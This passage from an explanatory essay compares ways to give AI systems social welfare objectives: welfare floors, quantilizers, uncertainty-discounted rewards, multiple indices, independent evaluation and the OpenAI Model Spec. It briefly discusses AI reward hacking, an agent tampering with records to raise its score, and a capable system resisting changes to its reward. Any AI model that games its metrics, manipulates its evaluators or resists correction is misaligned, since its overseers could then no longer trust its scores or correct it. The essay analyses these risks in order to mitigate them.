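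| Chance of choosing B | Welfare, half with health at 0.5 | Welfare, half with health at 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.025 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 70% | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a floor, the system always chooses B. A floor of −0.01 limits the chance of choosing B to 70%, and a floor of zero requires an even chance of A and B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like extra weight on the people it protects. Here the −0.01 floor makes people in the first half count 1.8 times as much as people in the second, which moves the combined weight on health to 3/7, where A and B tie. The method therefore replaces a dispute about how much health should count with one about how much loss people should have to accept. The dispute about loss may be easier to settle, but its answer still determines the weight on health.

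When the system makes many decisions, the floor applies to each person's total, so the system can often make up for a loss on one decision with a gain on another. The same method can set floors for groups.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrated welfare floors with people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Maximising average welfare left some of them worse off than random choices would have, and so did RLHF. Floors prevented this by construction, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. The researchers calculated these results from estimated preferences and did not deploy a system, so they show how much floors would lower average welfare if the estimates are right.

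People who know the rule may also exaggerate their weights. If the half who would give health 0.5 claimed 0.6 instead, the average weight would rise from 0.4 to 0.45 and the system would switch from B to A. One remedy is to draw a person at random for each decision and follow that person's choice, since nobody can then gain by lying. But this method can lose almost all the attainable welfare if a few people care intensely about something and many mildly prefer the opposite. That pattern did not arise in the four data sets.

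In the same model, RLHF has the same average impact as picking a random labeller for each question and copying their choice. A developer who recruits labellers is therefore already deciding how much different people count, usually without saying so. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives power to whoever sets the weights and floors, and they leave open who that should be.

The guarantees also cover only the attributes in the model. If the designer left schooling out, someone who cares mainly about schooling could lose a great deal without falling below any floor. Because the method infers the strength of preferences from choices, people who choose inconsistently will appear to care less.

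### What no social objective can satisfy

Arrow's theorem may be less of an obstacle for AI systems than for elections. It assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and Eckersley notes that this may not apply to AI. But other theorems show that some widely shared principles contradict one another no matter how much anyone knows about preferences. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved this for four principles about populations.

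Suppose some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Making these people slightly happier and adding a much larger group whose lives are barely worth living is no worse, because nobody loses and the added lives are worth living. If the added group is large enough, aversion to inequality implies that it is at least as good for everyone to have the same wellbeing, at a level just above that of the added group. Making everyone slightly happier after that is better. The final population is therefore better than the original, but its lives are still barely worth living, which contradicts the initial assumption.

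Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Leaving some pairs unranked removes the contradiction, but at least two of the four comparisons must stay unranked, because any three would settle the fourth. A system could instead assign probabilities to which outcome is better. Eckersley proves that, in a cycle of n principles, at least one must then have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is 25% here. In Condorcet's voting cycle with three options, the bound is a third. If a third of the voters lose each majority vote, drawing one voter at random meets that bound exactly.

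These results are a serious problem for an instruction to maximise social welfare over all possible futures. They matter less for the funder, whose two programmes will change the size of the population only slightly. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this theorem by fixing the set of people in advance. But that gives people who don't exist yet no say, and Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could amount to a dictatorship of the present.

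### Optimising less

An index with errors does less damage if the system doesn't fully maximise it. Eckersley suggests choosing at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best, and links this to Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks a set of ordinary options by score and picks at random from the top portion, such as the top tenth.

Suppose an index that has a correlation of 0.54 with true welfare ranks 1,000 options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top-ranked option is on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in true welfare, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth averages only about 0.95. But suppose one option is a disaster, ten standard deviations below the mean, and the index wrongly ranks it first. A maximiser will choose it, whereas the quantilizer has a 1% chance of doing so and still averages about 0.84.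 With these numbers, the quantilizer does better on average if the chance of such an error is above about 7%.

This protection depends on the error being rare among high-scoring options. If many gas plants have learnt to make extra waste in order to destroy it, a random choice from the top tenth will probably be one of them. If every high-scoring programme neglects the same omitted attribute, random choice doesn't help.

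Another approach is to trust the score less where it looks unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains a system that makes several estimates of each action's value and receives ratings from several annotators. When the estimates or the ratings disagree, the system reduces the reward. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included simple grid worlds and simulated robots, though the annotators were also simulated.

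This is one of the few remedies aimed at measurement. It assumes, as Singha acknowledges, that errors in the reward tend to be larger where uncertainty is greater. But assessors who share a mistake agree, so the system would rely on them, just as averaging several language models preserves a preference they share.

Discounting also changes the weights. If a system scaled each part of an ESG score by the average correlation between agencies, environmental performance (0.53) would count about 1.8 times as much as governance (0.30), only because the agencies agree about it more. The system would then neglect whatever people find hard to measure.

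When a designer can't reward something important, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recommends weaker rewards for what is easy to reward. The paper extends Holmström and Milgrom's case for weaker incentives from employees to AI systems. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers, so the designer may have to reward speed less than seems ideal. Weaker rewards help with attributes that a social impact index leaves out, but they also make the car slower on an empty road.

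### One index or several

*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) argues against a standard ESG rating because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and nobody would have a reason to look for a better one. Yet three of the four researchers had warned, in their study of six rating agencies, that diverging ratings weaken companies' incentives to improve. A standard would give a clear target both to companies that want to improve and to those that only want a higher score.

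They propose standardising what companies disclose and the categories raters use, while leaving raters free to interpret the data. Raters would still disagree, but about opinions instead of facts. This seems too hopeful, given that Christensen and colleagues found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more.

Having several ratings also lets researchers estimate how noisy each one is. Berg and colleagues used ratings from up to seven agencies to filter the noise from another agency's rating, and estimated that noise makes up more than 60% of a rating. After the correction, the link between ESG scores and share returns more than doubled. But the method can't detect errors that the agencies share, and a link with returns doesn't show that a score measures social benefit.

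An AI system with several indices needs a rule for combining them. Averaging them produces another composite index. The system could instead maximise whichever index is lowest. On the curve in the earlier worked example, where true welfare is 2a + b, a system that maximises a + 2b alone loses 20% of attainable welfare. A system that maximises the lower of the two formulas sets a and b equal and loses 5%. But if both formulas reward the same empty reporting, using both doesn't help.

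The system could also refuse any change that lowers one of the indices. That would rule out a trade-off that Berg and colleagues criticise, in which a company scoring 60 on its treatment of women and 20 on its treatment of LGBTQ+ people improves the second score at the expense of the first and keeps its average of 40. It would also prevent the funder from switching between programmes A and B, so whichever came first would stay.

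### Independent evaluation after the fact

A designer can also let someone else judge the results later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract, which can't cover everything that might happen. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The worker walks round it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because a court, an employer or ordinary custom would hold them responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. People sometimes leave gaps in a contract deliberately, for a third party to fill once more is known, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of AI rewards could do the same.

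For a social objective, this would mean that the system running a programme neither keeps the records nor calculates the final score. An agent without access to patients' files can't make ineligible patients eligible. Evaluators can also look for harm that nobody thought to include in the index, so this remedy can address scope as well as measurement.

The evaluation doesn't have to catch every false claim. In the earlier example, a unit of effort adds 2 to the score if it goes into the best real work and 3 if it goes into empty reporting. If evaluators later cancel an empty claim with probability p, reporting adds 3(1 − p) on average, which is less than 2 when p is above a third. This works only if the system's final reward depends on the later evaluation and the system can't influence the evaluators.

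It is hard to keep evaluators independent when the people they evaluate pay them, as carbon developers pay their auditors. Even disinterested evaluators can disagree, as did the two academic teams that studied the same forest projects. And a training process that needs thousands of scores a minute can't rely on results that take years, such as whether children grew up healthier. Designers would still need a quick index, which they could correct when slower results came in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue from an analogy with economics and law, not from experiments, and they expect that a sufficiently capable system might resist changes to its reward.

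### Giving the system no welfare index

Leading developers don't publicly tell their general-purpose models to maximise a measure of social welfare. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority. OpenAI argues that if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

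The October version gives models more room for judgement. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can handle situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five values, none of which is a total to maximise: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the people it affects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

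The new version also warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think as a decision. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged.

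Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A model with a good character might care a great deal about social benefit, but it would have to weigh that against its other concerns without a formula.

A critic could reply that a model that relies on judgement still applies weights, but hidden ones. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's five values often conflict, and OpenAI says that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make. If a funder asks a model to pick the better of A and B, and it answers "A", it has in effect set the weight on health above 3/7. That weight may come from labellers' choices during training, which nobody intended as a policy on health spending.

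The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that a formula would be better. A model can give the funder the 75-cent question instead of an answer, which fits OpenAI's guidance well. Researchers can also estimate a model's hidden weights by offering it many pairs of programmes and finding where its choice switches. Shi and colleagues' test suggests they would have to repeat this whenever the instructions changed.

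Such rules also don't prevent someone else from supplying an index. A ministry could still tell a model to raise its country's HDI as cheaply as possible, and the main protection against a bad formula would be the model's understanding of what the ministry wanted. OpenAI has also moved its guidance on controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override, although Mowshowitz reports that this may change little in practice. Side effects often involve attributes that an index leaves out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

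### Which disagreements each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Scope | Measurement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only where the weights agree | No | Only if rival measures are included | Yes |
| Add up preferences, with floors | No | No | Yes |
| Quantilizers | Little | Rare, large errors | Little |
| Discount uncertain rewards | No | Errors that show up as disagreement | No |
| Weaker rewards on measured tasks | Partly | No | No |
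| Several indices | Partly | Errors the indices don't share | Partly |
| Independent evaluation | Partly | Yes | No |
| No welfare index | Left to judgement | Left to judgement | Left to judgement |

The remedies with the most developed theory deal with weights, although differences in measurement caused most of the disagreement among ESG ratings. Weights matter more in close choices like the one between A and B, but the choice of measure can decide even those. If the funder judged health by days lost to illness instead of vaccination rates, B would be ahead on both attributes, and the two halves of the district would have no reason to disagree.
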